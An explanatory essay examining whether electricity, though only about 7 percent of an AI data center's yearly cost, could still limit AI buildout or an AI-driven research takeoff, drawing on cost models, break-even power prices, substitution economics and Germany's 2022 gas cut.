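# Electricity's small share of AI computing costs and what it means for an AI takeoff

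## The argument that AI developers can pay almost any price for power

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips that train AI models and run them for users. The chips and the equipment that cools them use a great deal of electricity. The campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's Stargate project is planned to draw 1.2 gigawatts. That equals the peak load of 313,000 American family homes, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* in Works in Progress.

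Electricity nonetheless makes up only roughly a tenth or less of such a site's total cost of ownership, which is its yearly cost with the price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. Most of the money goes on chips. Many analysts conclude that AI developers (the companies that train large models, and the cloud companies that build for them) will pay almost any price for power, so a shortage won't hold them back. Others accept the same cost figure but still think that power is what limits AI.

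The disagreement matters most for a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that capabilities grow much faster than before. AI systems write code, run experiments and find better ways to train models, and the better models then do the next round of research faster. Each round needs computing, because the AI systems and their experiments both run on chips. If the number of working chips stops growing, for example because there is too little electricity, progress has to come from better methods on the same hardware.

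Step by step, the argument that it will not runs as follows:

1. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing.
2. So even a large rise in its price adds little to the total.
3. So developers will outbid other users of electricity and pay extra for faster supply.
4. So power will not slow the growth of AI.
5. So power is no brake on a takeoff.

The fullest statement of the first four steps is *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, an essay that the research group Epoch AI published in December 2025. It covers the American buildout up to 2030 and does not discuss takeoff, so the fifth step is a further inference.

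### Power, energy and a missing door latch

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. Energy is the total used over time, so drawing one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. Drying a load of clothes might take four kilowatt-hours, which costs 64 cents at the average American household rate of 16 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, worked through the same conversion for an AI cluster. Their example has 20,480 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Counting each chip's share of the servers and network around it, a chip needs 1,389 watts, so the cluster needs 28.4 megawatts of capacity. They assumed that the equipment runs at 80 percent of that on average, and that the whole site uses 1.25 times as much power as its computing equipment does. (Engineers call this ratio power usage effectiveness,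 or PUE; the extra goes on cooling and losses.) Over the 8,760 hours of a year that gives

28.4 MW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 h ≈ 249,000 megawatt-hours,

and a bill of $20.7 million at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The developer pays mostly for energy, in kilowatt-hours. What it has to secure before it can switch anything on is power: plants, lines and transformers that can deliver those megawatts to that site at any hour.

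The price of electricity is what a kilowatt-hour costs someone who can already get it, which is different from whether anyone can deliver enough power to a particular place by a particular date. In most markets, scarcity raises the price and the higher price draws in supply, but a developer who offers twice the going rate per kilowatt-hour does not move up the queue to connect to the American grid. According to Works in Progress, grid operators study requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place in line, so a valuable project can wait for years behind a speculative one that will never be built. The median wait for power plants rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, and large users of power wait in a separate queue with a similar backlog.

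An input that is a trivial cost can also be a binding constraint, meaning that its shortage limits how much gets made, however plentiful everything else is. Suppose a carmaker builds 1,000 cars a day and fits each with door latches that cost $20 in all. If the latches triple in price, each car costs $40 more, which hardly matters on a $30,000 car. But if a fire at the supplier cuts deliveries to enough latches for 600 cars, the carmaker can finish only 600 cars a day. It would gladly pay fifty times the old price for another set, because a set is now worth most of the profit on a car, but no offer produces more latches this week. The carmaker can outbid a rival for latches, but then the rival finishes fewer cars.

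The cheapness of the part explains why the carmaker would pay so much. It tells nobody how long the supplier will take to rebuild.

### Where the steps turn from price to time

The first two steps concern price alone. If electricity is a share *s* of total cost and its price rises by a factor of *m*, total cost rises by *s* × (*m* − 1). At a share of one tenth, doubling the price adds 10 percent and tripling it adds 20 percent. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a March 2026 interview that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run, and would cost $1.50 if the price of power doubled. That 7 percent rise implies that electricity is 7 percent of the total. He did not think a developer would notice the extra ten cents, given how much more useful the models were becoming.

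Step 2 depends on chips staying expensive. In the same interview, Dylan Patel said energy might become 30 percent of a cluster's cost if developers moved to custom chips and Nvidia's profit margins fell. At that share, tripling the price of power would raise the total cost by 60 percent, and it would be hard to claim that developers could pay almost any price.

Step 3 combines two claims, that AI developers can outbid other users and that they can pay for faster supply. Outbidding moves existing supply from one buyer to another, and it works only where the other party is free to sell. Epoch AI suggests, for instance, that AI companies could buy up many of the gas turbines that other customers have on order. Paying for faster supply means choosing a source that costs more but arrives sooner, and there is good evidence that developers do this. In a handful of American examples that Epoch AI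 cites, gas turbines adapted from jet engines have cost over 50 percent more than the efficient combined-cycle plants that utilities prefer. But smaller simple-cycle turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for a large combined-cycle plant.

SemiAnalysis (2026) counted more than 5 gigawatts of generation "behind the meter" (on the customer's own side of the grid connection) that Microsoft had signed for so far in 2026. It also counted 930 megawatts at Google, which until then had been the most reluctant of the big companies to burn gas on site. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is putting $3.4 billion into on-site gas turbines.

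By the same turbine figures, paying more shortens the wait by a year and a half to two years, but the faster option still takes a year and a half. Money can't remove some other obstacles at all. Oracle had to issue a force majeure notice, the contract clause for events outside a company's control, on a data center project in New Mexico after state regulators blocked the gas pipeline that was to serve it, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

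CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025) estimates that a large cloud company would pay almost 25 percent more for energy that came online a year sooner. That premium is modest compared with "almost any price", but it is probably too low for AI data centers, because a year's delay costs more when the equipment left waiting is more expensive. CRA modelled a site that costs $12 million per megawatt to build and $1 million per megawatt each year to keep its technology current. For a site full of Nvidia's recent server racks, Epoch AI estimated a yearly total of $8.5 million per megawatt.

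Electricity's share of costs can't establish step 4. For power not to slow AI, suppliers have to add it about as fast as chipmakers add chips, and buyers' willingness to pay helps only to the extent that suppliers can respond in time. The cost models assume that they will. Epoch AI's model, for example, assumes that the grid supplies the whole site, which is reasonable for pricing electricity but doesn't show whether the grid can deliver it.

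Epoch AI's essay addresses this gap. Most of it is about supply, and it compares new gas plants, solar power, and spare grid capacity that data centers could use if they cut their draw at peak times with an assumed American AI demand of 100 gigawatts by 2030. It also answers the argument that decades of flat American electricity supply prove the country cannot build. Real electricity prices have barely moved in twenty years. If demand had been pressing against a supply that could not grow, prices should have risen, so it is more likely that Americans did not want much more power. This is a good reply to the claim that the country has lost the ability to build, but it is weaker evidence about how fast the country can build, because for most of that time nobody was trying to build fast.

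Epoch AI concludes from the supply and cost cases together that power shortages will add months, not years, to construction times. The cost case is that AI chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in the newest data centers, so even at triple the price, power would remain the much smaller bill, and a company willing to buy the chips will pay the premium. But the estimate of months depends on the supply case, and a reader who doubts that there will be enough turbines or spare grid capacity shouldn't accept it just because electricity is cheap.

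Step 5 requires even more, because demand for computing in a takeoff could grow much faster than the trend from which Epoch AI projected its 100 gigawatts, and suppliers would have to keep up. Delays would also matter more. A six-month delay is a nuisance in a buildout that lasts until 2030, but it would take up half of a takeoff in which AI compressed several years of research progress into one.

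### Who holds the argument and who does not

Epoch AI argued against a view it found everywhere in AI circles, that China will win the AI race by default because it is good at building power and America is bad at it. Epoch attributed this view to, among others, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia.

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a June 2024 chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to need about 10 gigawatts by 2028 and 100 gigawatts by 2030, the latter more than a fifth of American electricity production. He wrote that power had already become the binding constraint. There was little spare capacity, long-term contracts tied up most of it, and while a buyer might wait a year for chips, the lead times for power, land and permits were much longer. He accepted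 that developers would pay, writing that willingness to spend did not seem to be the constraint, but he still expected power to limit them.

He disagreed with Epoch AI less than their headlines suggest. He thought that natural gas could power even the 100-gigawatt cluster, with about $100 billion of new plants that would take around two years each to build. The obstacles he saw were climate commitments and slow permits, which he called "entirely self-made". He argued that America would fail to act in time, and he feared that the data centers would go to the Middle East instead. Eighteen months later, Epoch AI could point to companies that were already acting.

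Huang's remarks are a poorer fit for the view that Epoch AI attributes to him. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that his reasons were possible new state regulations in America and China's energy subsidies for companies that use Chinese chips. Later the same day he issued a softer statement, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America". His remark "Power is free", which Gizmodo quotes from the same interview, also refers to those subsidies, which have reportedly cut some Chinese data centers' energy bills by up to half. His remarks about power are therefore about its price. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of AI computing, halving the bill saves a twentieth of the total, which would not decide a race. The share in China may well be higher, since it depends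 on the chips, but the Epoch AI essay's cost argument directly counters his remarks.

People in the industry disagreed about this before Aschenbrenner wrote. In early 2024 Elon Musk predicted that by the following year there would not be enough electricity to run all the chips. Patel and colleagues, who quoted him that March, thought he was mostly right about the physical limits. They attributed 80 percent of the cost of owning an AI chip to capital and only 20 percent to hosting, which covers the building and its electricity. They saw no contradiction between that small share and a shortage, and their article's subtitle named data centers, not chips, as the limit.

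By March 2026 Dylan Patel was making nearly the full argument. He said that chips were now the biggest bottleneck and that money and ingenuity would solve the power problem, with ship engines, fuel cells and converted jet engines if necessary. A power plant could cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as a combined-cycle plant, he argued, and add only a few cents to the hourly cost of a chip. He was confident because power equipment came from a variety of suppliers. His firm was tracking 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment, which had hundreds of gigawatts of orders between them. But he said labor, especially electricians, was a very large constraint.

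His own firm's reports explain why developers would pay high prices for power, but also give some reason to doubt the argument. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimated that an AI cloud earns $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so developers accept on-site power that is often much more expensive than the grid's. Six months later, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US Grid Constraints* that the grid could not add capacity fast enough and that the largest buyers could now get the power they needed only by generating it on site. On this account, developers can pay for more power because on-site generation gives them an alternative to the grid.

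On the other side, Maryam Cope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* that power supply, rather than silicon, now limits how quickly companies can deploy new AI computing. The bottlenecks she lists include grid connections, transformers, permits and local politics. She grants that markets can overcome these bottlenecks over time but doubts that rival nations will have that time, which is the main point in dispute.

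Some of the largest buyers and sellers of AI computing agreed with her in the autumn of 2026. Huang called power one of the major bottlenecks for the next couple of years, according to Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally*. Musk, whose company SpaceX builds AI data centers, said that power, cooling and infrastructure held back deployment more than chips did. Both have an interest in blaming power, since Nvidia sells the chips that would otherwise be blamed, and Musk was speaking on an earnings call about his plans to make turbine parts in-house, which he said could bring power online 12 to 18 months sooner than competitors can. But Musk's spending plans are consistent with his claim. He wants SpaceX to add 20 gigawatts of power and cooling in 2027 so that neither delays the roughly 13 gigawatts of computing it plans to have running by the end of that year.

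## What one gigawatt of AI computing costs in a year

The finding that electricity is a small share of AI computing costs comes from cost models, including a detailed one that Epoch AI published in 2026. In that model, a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned and run by a large cloud company, costs $8.5 billion a year.

Epoch AI modeled the site as filled with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each a liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 chips. The gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, and cooling takes additional power. Epoch AI built on an earlier model by Amelia Michael, which covered a 100-megawatt site of older H100 servers. Her estimate was $10.8 million per megawatt a year, about a quarter more than Epoch AI's.

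### From purchase prices to a yearly bill

To compare a rack that a company buys once with electricity that it buys every hour, Epoch AI multiplied each purchase price by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that falls on each year of the item's life. If investors expect a yearly return of *r* and the item lasts *n* years, the factor is

*r*(1 + *r*)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1).

Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 million of servers costs $240,000 a year and $1 million of building costs $130,000. If the servers last five years, $200,000 of their yearly cost covers the purchase price and the other $40,000 is the cost of finance. For example, at a return of 8 percent, the formula gives 0.25 for equipment that lasts five years and 0.13 for a building that lasts twelve. Epoch AI used the average return that lenders and shareholders require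 from computer services companies.

| Cost line | What Epoch AI based it on | How it enters the yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | The number of racks a gigawatt can feed, at SemiAnalysis's cost estimates | 24% of the purchase price |
| Building | A construction cost index for the main American markets, plus 7–10% for liquid cooling | 13% of the purchase price |
| Substations | Transformer capacity, at a grid operator's unit costs | Spread over their life |
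| Fiber links to other sites | Distance, cost per kilometer and equipment | Spread over their life |
| Land | Acres per megawatt at 18 large data centers, at 2024 land prices | The return the money could earn elsewhere |
| Electricity | Power use and 2024 industrial prices | Running cost |
| Maintenance | A life-cycle estimate, checked against company filings | Running cost |
| Staff | Headcount from a consultancy's analysis, at advertised wages | Running cost |
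| Taxes | Property and payroll taxes, less the abatements that large sites obtain | Running cost |
| Water | Typical use at AI sites, at the average commercial price | Running cost |

The model includes no sales tax because most states exempt data center equipment. The largest costs are the servers, the building and the networking, as Epoch AI noted in a separate analysis of how much the buildout adds to American GDP. Electricity ranks fourth or lower.

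Outside figures allow a rough check on the total. The broker Bernstein estimated that a GB200 rack costs $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Using Epoch AI's factors to convert these to annual costs, the hardware costs $816,000 a year and the infrastructure $325,000. In the March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said that a single rack now draws 120 or 140 kilowatts. At 130 kilowatts each, a gigawatt can power about 7,700 racks, which cost $8.8 billion a year excluding electricity.

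That is a little more than Epoch AI's whole total. (Bernstein's total of $35 billion per gigawatt covers only about 5,900 racks, presumably because its gigawatt includes the power for cooling.) Part of the gap may come from the infrastructure figure, which works out to $19 million per megawatt. That is high for a building, and it may include networking. If Bernstein is closer to the truth, electricity's share is even smaller than Epoch AI's numbers imply.

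### The electricity bill

The bill follows from the size of the site, its overhead, how hard the equipment works, and the price:

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 h ≈ 7.1 terawatt-hours, or 7.1 billion kWh

7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

The 1.14 is the PUE that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates for data centers specialized in AI. The 0.71 is utilization, the equipment's average power draw over a year as a fraction of its maximum. The price of 8.34 cents is the 2024 average for industrial customers, weighted toward the states with the most data center projects. The $0.59 billion bill is 7 percent of $8.5 billion, which matches the share Dylan Patel's figures imply for an H100.

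Electricity's share of the total does not depend much on how heavily the site is used. If the racks ran at full power every hour of the year, the electricity bill would be $0.83 billion, still under 10 percent of the total. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4 elsewhere, but that value is for a site at peak operation, and multiplying it by the average utilization would overstate the yearly bill by 23 percent.

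The peak ratio does affect how much power a site's owner has to secure. A site with a gigawatt of computing equipment uses and pays for about 0.81 gigawatts on average, including cooling. But it may need 1.4 gigawatts in its most demanding hour, about 70 percent more than its average use. Only about 0.57 of those 1.4 gigawatts go to the AI chips. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, networking, cooling and losses.

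If the price of electricity goes up and nothing else changes, the yearly cost moves as follows.

| Electricity price | Cents per kWh | Electricity bill | Total yearly cost | Increase | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 8.3 | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | – | 7% |
| Doubled | 16.7 | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 7% | 13% |
| Tripled | 25.0 | $1.77 billion | $9.7 billion | 14% | 18% |
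| Ten times as high | 83.4 | $5.91 billion | $13.8 billion | 63% | 43% |

The table supports Epoch AI's point about tripled electricity prices, since the power bill would still be less than a quarter of all other costs. Actual price rises have been smaller. Nikita Ostrovsky reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that wholesale electricity in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76 percent more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If a gigawatt site's whole power bill rose by 76 percent, its total yearly cost would rise by about 5 percent.

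The model leaves out on-site generation, which Epoch AI notes would probably raise the cost of the facility. Dylan Patel put combined-cycle plants at about $1,500 per kilowatt and thought developers could pay as much as $3,500 for equipment available sooner. For a site that needs 1.4 gigawatts at peak, the generating equipment would cost $2.1 billion at the lower price and $4.9 billion at the higher one. At the building factor of 0.13, the more expensive equipment costs $0.64 billion a year, or 9 cents for each kilowatt-hour the site uses, compared with 4 cents for the combined-cycle plant. Fuel, upkeep and spare units are extra in both cases. The quicker equipment adds about $0.36 billion a year, or 4 percent of the site's total.

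### How chip prices and chip lives change the share

Electricity's 7 percent share depends more on assumptions about chips than about electricity. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The power bill is $0.59 billion either way, so electricity's share is 4.5 percent in the first case and 8.4 percent in the second. A shorter chip life lowers that share but makes the site as a whole a much worse investment.

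Investors disagree about how long chips stay economically useful. According to Dylan Patel, the investor Michael Burry thinks it is three years or less, because each new Nvidia generation does several times more work for perhaps twice the price. On that view, the rent for an H100 might fall from $2 an hour to $1 and then to 70 cents. Patel thought chips would keep their value because there were too few new ones to replace the old, and he cited AI companies that had signed contracts to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour for two or three more years. Those deals are good evidence that old chips still earned well in early 2026, but weaker evidence of how long chips will stay useful once supply catches up.

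Cheaper chips would raise electricity's share of the cost. At 130 kilowatts, Bernstein's GB200 rack uses about $77,000 of electricity a year, which is 6 percent of its yearly cost. That share would rise to 9.5 percent if the price of the computing hardware halved, and to 13 percent if it fell to a quarter of today's level. If the hardware were free, the share would be 19 percent, because the owner would still have to pay for the building and everything else in it. With hardware at a quarter of today's price, tripling the price of electricity would raise the rack's yearly cost by 25 percent, compared with 13 percent now.

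Hardware prices have room to fall because much of what buyers pay Nvidia is profit margin. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that Nvidia's standard cluster of H100 servers cost $8,665 per chip to make. Multiplying by 0.24 to get a yearly cost gives about $2,080. In the H100 cluster that Patel and colleagues described in 2024, each chip's share of the power bill came to about $1,010 a year, so a developer who could buy at manufacturing cost would spend about a third of its hardware and electricity budget on electricity. This is close to the 30 percent that Dylan Patel thought possible with custom chips and lower margins. Adding the cost of the building, at the $12 million per megawatt that CRA assumed, lowers electricity's share to 19 percent.

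Google has already moved partway in this direction by designing its own AI chips, called TPUs, which cost it less than other companies' chips would, according to Cottier and colleagues. They did not calculate the effect on electricity's share, but the arithmetic above suggests that the share is higher at Google than at a developer that buys from Nvidia.

For now the most advanced hardware is getting more expensive per gigawatt. In the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel said that quotes of $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt cover only the computing equipment. Multiplying by 0.24 to get a yearly cost gives $9.6 to $12 billion, which would put a $0.59 billion power bill below 6 percent of the yearly total, even before counting the building.

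Figures from Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, imply a higher share. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, its chairman Young Liu expected electricity for a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's next generation of racks to cost $1.3 billion a year, and depreciation on the hardware to be about six times as much. Electricity would then be a seventh of the two combined. However, depreciation excludes financing costs, and the electricity bill implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour even if the site draws a full gigawatt all year, which is nearly twice the price Epoch AI used.

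An earlier study by Cottier and colleagues gave a similar result. It covered 41 models released up to the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. On average, electricity made up 9 percent of the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run. AI chips made up 44 percent, the rest of the servers 29 percent, and the network that links them 17 percent. To work out the hardware cost of a run, the researchers assumed that hardware lost about 28 percent of its value in a year, based on how fast new chips were improving in performance for their price. They left out the cost of the building, which Epoch AI's 7 percent includes, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that electricity's share has fallen.

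Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), including experiments and researchers' pay. Energy was 2 to 6 percent of that cost, and staff pay, including equity, was 29 to 49 percent. The 2 to 6 percent figure is the better guide to how much a rise in electricity prices would hurt an AI company, because the total includes researchers, whom the company must pay whatever power costs. They added that regulation and logistics might still make power hard to get.

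### How much "almost any price" comes to

The break-even electricity price is the highest price per kilowatt-hour at which a data center still covers its costs. Calculating it requires knowing what the data center earns. In the March interview, Dwarkesh Patel, the host, put the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 to $13 billion a year, and Dylan Patel put it at roughly $10 billion. Dylan Patel and Epoch AI both count only the computing equipment's power when they measure gigawatts, so the rents can be compared with Epoch AI's costs.

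A cloud company that has not yet bought anything will build only if the rent covers all its costs. In Epoch AI's model, everything except electricity costs $7.91 billion a year. A rent of $10 billion a year leaves $2.09 billion for 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours, or 29 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rent of $13 billion leaves $5.09 billion, or 72 cents per kilowatt-hour. The company can therefore pay about three and a half to eight and a half times the 2024 electricity price and still cover its costs.

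Once the company has bought the chips and put up the building, it can't recover the $7.91 billion by switching off, so it should run the site as long as the rent is more than the electricity bill. If the rent is $10 billion a year, that holds until electricity reaches $1.41 per kilowatt-hour, 17 times the 2024 price. At $13 billion, the limit is $1.83, or 22 times the 2024 price.

The gap between the two limits is $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, which is the yearly cost of the chips, the building and everything else except electricity, divided by the kilowatt-hours the site uses in a year. If electricity cost $1.00 per kilowatt-hour, the owner would pay $7.1 billion a year for it. That would leave $2.9 billion of the $10 billion rent to cover $7.9 billion of other costs. The owner would lose $5 billion a year by running the site and $7.9 billion by stopping, so it would keep running the site but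 would not build another like it.

Dylan Patel's figures for a single H100 provide a different kind of check. Apart from power, the chip cost about $1.30 an hour to own and run, and a typical long-term rent was $2 an hour. Since the chip uses about 1.4 kilowatt-hours an hour, buying it would have been worthwhile at electricity prices up to about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an owner who had already bought it could have kept running it at prices up to $1.44.

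The limit before purchase is less robust than it looks, because it depends on how long the chips last.

| | Rent of $10 billion a year | Rent of $13 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase, chips last 3 years | A loss even with free electricity | 8 cents per kWh |
| Before purchase, Epoch AI's standard life | 29 cents | 72 cents |
| Before purchase, chips last 7 years | 51 cents | 93 cents |
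| After purchase | $1.41 | $1.83 |

If Burry is right about chip lives, a developer at these rents can't afford to pay more for power than it does now. Its problem would be the cost of chips, and cheaper electricity would hardly help, since even at a rent of $13 billion, free power would save it only $0.59 billion. So "almost any price" holds for a developer who expects chips to last about as long as the big cloud companies say. Once the chips are installed, it holds much more strongly, however long they are expected to last.

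Both limits are far above what most electricity users pay. Even the lower one, 29 cents, is nearly twice the average American household rate, so AI developers would outbid most other users if price alone decided who got the power.

### What the break-even prices leave out

The calculation holds rents fixed. If electricity became expensive everywhere, companies would build fewer data centers, computing would become scarcer, and rents would rise, which would raise the break-even price. In the August 2026 interview, Dylan Patel put the usual price at $10 to $15 million per megawatt and said it had begun to climb. SpaceX had sold computing to Anthropic and Google for $25 to $40 million per megawatt, although Patel expected most deals to stay under $20 million even at the end of 2027.

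If computing rents for $20 billion per gigawatt per year and costs match Epoch AI's estimates, a developer that has not yet bought anything could pay up to $1.71 per kilowatt-hour for electricity. But Patel also expected Nvidia and the memory makers to raise their own prices once they saw how much computing was selling for, which would leave developers less to spend on power. If equipment costs $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt and the building, upkeep and taxes cost another $2 billion a year, the same rent supports an electricity price of only about 85 cents to $1.18 per kilowatt-hour.

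According to Patel, most computing is rented out before anyone builds it, and he said in March that the vast majority of OpenAI's was on five-year deals. A cloud company that has agreed a fixed rent can't raise it when its power bill goes up, so the break-even price for existing contracts stays where it was at signing. The limit after purchase is also slightly too high because it leaves out maintenance and staff. Every $100 million of these costs lowers the limit by 1.4 cents.

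An AI company that runs its own models may value computing at much more than the rent. Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. A company earning that much would keep its chips running even if electricity cost several dollars per kilowatt-hour, unless it had a cheaper way to get the same computing. But not all of its chips earn revenue. Patel estimates that AI companies have used about 60 percent of their computing for research and training, which is hard to value in dollars per year.

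Neither limit accounts for delays in getting power, during which chips earn nothing no matter how much their owner would pay per kilowatt-hour. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that it would be worth paying at least double American power prices to open a data center a year sooner, so a developer that counts the value of an earlier start will bid higher than these figures suggest. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs for a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and one in the United States, but it also left out differences in how long a large site waits for a grid connection.

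The electricity price at which owners would switch off chips they have already bought also differs from one chip to another. If rents for an H100 fell to 70 cents an hour, its owner would switch it off once electricity cost more than about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a site full of new racks would keep running until the price reached at least $1.41. A company that can't get more power has a reason to replace old chips even when electricity is cheap, because the latest generation does, by Patel's estimate, three to five times as much work with the same power.

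## Germany's 2022 gas cut and a 150-megawatt AI cluster on a fixed power budget

Electricity makes up about 7 percent of an AI data center's annual cost. One way to estimate how much output a site loses in a power cut is to multiply that share by the size of the cut. By this method, a 10 percent cut would lower output by 0.7 percent. An economic theorem supports the method for small cuts, but economists have good evidence that it can be badly wrong for large ones.

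### What a cost share reveals

The theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, applies to an economy that uses its resources efficiently. A small change in one industry's productivity changes total output by the size of that change times the industry's sales as a fraction of GDP. Similarly, a small cut in the supply of an input reduces output by roughly the input's cost share times the cut.

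The rule follows because a firm buys electricity until the last kilowatt-hour earns only as much as it costs, so the price measures what that last kilowatt-hour is worth. Earlier ones are worth more. A data center that loses 1 percent of its power can slow its chips a little and give up the kilowatt-hours it valued least. If it loses 30 percent, it also gives up kilowatt-hours that may be worth many times their price, and its electricity bill doesn't show how much more they are worth.

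Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem to large shocks. In their version, the damage depends on how easily firms can replace what is missing and on how industries supply one another, neither of which matters in the original theorem. They estimated that these effects almost tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. The economics blog Marginal Revolution had welcomed an earlier version of the paper in *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017). Rapid rises in the oil price came before almost all American recessions, and they seemed to matter far more than the size of the oil sector would suggest.

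Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). An elasticity of zero means that it cannot replace it at all. The usual way to put this into a calculation is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

y = [ s·e^r + (1 − s)·x^r ]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here *e* is the electricity a site has, *x* is everything else it uses, and *y* is the computing it produces, each as a fraction of its level before the cut. Electricity's share of costs before the cut is *s*. Output is an average of the two inputs, weighted by their cost shares, and the lower the elasticity, the closer the average is to the scarcer input. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes y = e^s·x^(1−s). At zero, output equals the smaller of *e* and *x*.

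Suppose electricity is 7 percent of costs and a site loses 30 percent of its power but keeps all its chips, so *e* is 0.7 and *x* is 1. At an elasticity of 0.1, *r* is −9, and 0.7 to the power −9 is 24.8. Seven percent of that is 1.73, and adding the other 0.93 gives 2.66. Raising 2.66 to the power −1/9 gives 0.90, so output falls by about 10 percent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if power falls 30% | Electricity's share of costs afterwards | Output gained if everything except power grows 43% |
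|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 7% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 99% | 15% |
| 0 | 30% | 100% | 0% |

The last column applies the same calculation to a growing industry, because a developer with 43 percent more chips and no more power has 30 percent less power for each chip. If the elasticity is zero, the new chips add no output.

The loss from a 30 percent cut stays below 5 percent until the elasticity drops below 0.2, and then it climbs quickly. Most of the risk is therefore in the bottom rows of the table. The cost share doesn't determine the elasticity, so a 7 percent share is compatible with a loss of either 2.5 percent or 30 percent.

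The third column shows what should happen to electricity's cost share if its price is free to rise. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) uses the change in cost share to estimate losses without knowing the elasticity of substitution. When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises so much that buyers spend more on it in total. The loss of output is then roughly the size of the cut (in logarithms) times the average of the old and new cost shares. World spending on crude oil rose from about 2 percent of GDP to 8 percent in the 1970s, so the right multiplier for the oil shock was about 5 percent. That is two and a half times the multiplier from Hulten's theorem, close to Baqaee and Farhi's "almost tripling".

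A 30 percent power cut would reduce output by a tenth only if electricity made up more than half of a site's costs. In the CES example, electricity would cost 12 times as much as before. An owner of already installed chips would still pay that, since its break-even price is at least about 17 times the 2024 price.

### The forecast for Germany and the warnings against it

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 publicly tested this kind of calculation. Russia had supplied 55 percent of the country's gas, and Germany had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by ship. Yet gas was only about 1 percent of national spending. Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that a stop to Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run, compared with a fall of 4.5 percent in the pandemic year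 of 2020.

Their main model covered 30 industries in 40 countries and let a shortage spread from one industry to the next. The largest loss it produced was 2.3 percent, which they rounded up to 3 to allow for effects they had left out. The CES function shows more simply that even a very small ability to replace gas prevents most of the loss. If gas has a share of 1 percent, a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 0.2 percent at an elasticity of 1, by 2.7 percent at an elasticity of 0.05, and by the full 20 percent at zero.

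Industry leaders thought the true value was close to zero. They argued that glassmaking needs gas, medicine bottles need glass and hospitals need medicine, so a gas shortage would eventually reach hospitals. Martin Brudermüller, the chief executive of the chemicals company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent of GDP, and the head of an industry-funded institute warned of up to three million more unemployed. The central bank estimated a loss of 5.1 percent, and the government decided to keep importing gas.

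Russia then cut the supply itself, reducing deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline in June 2022 and stopping them at the end of August.

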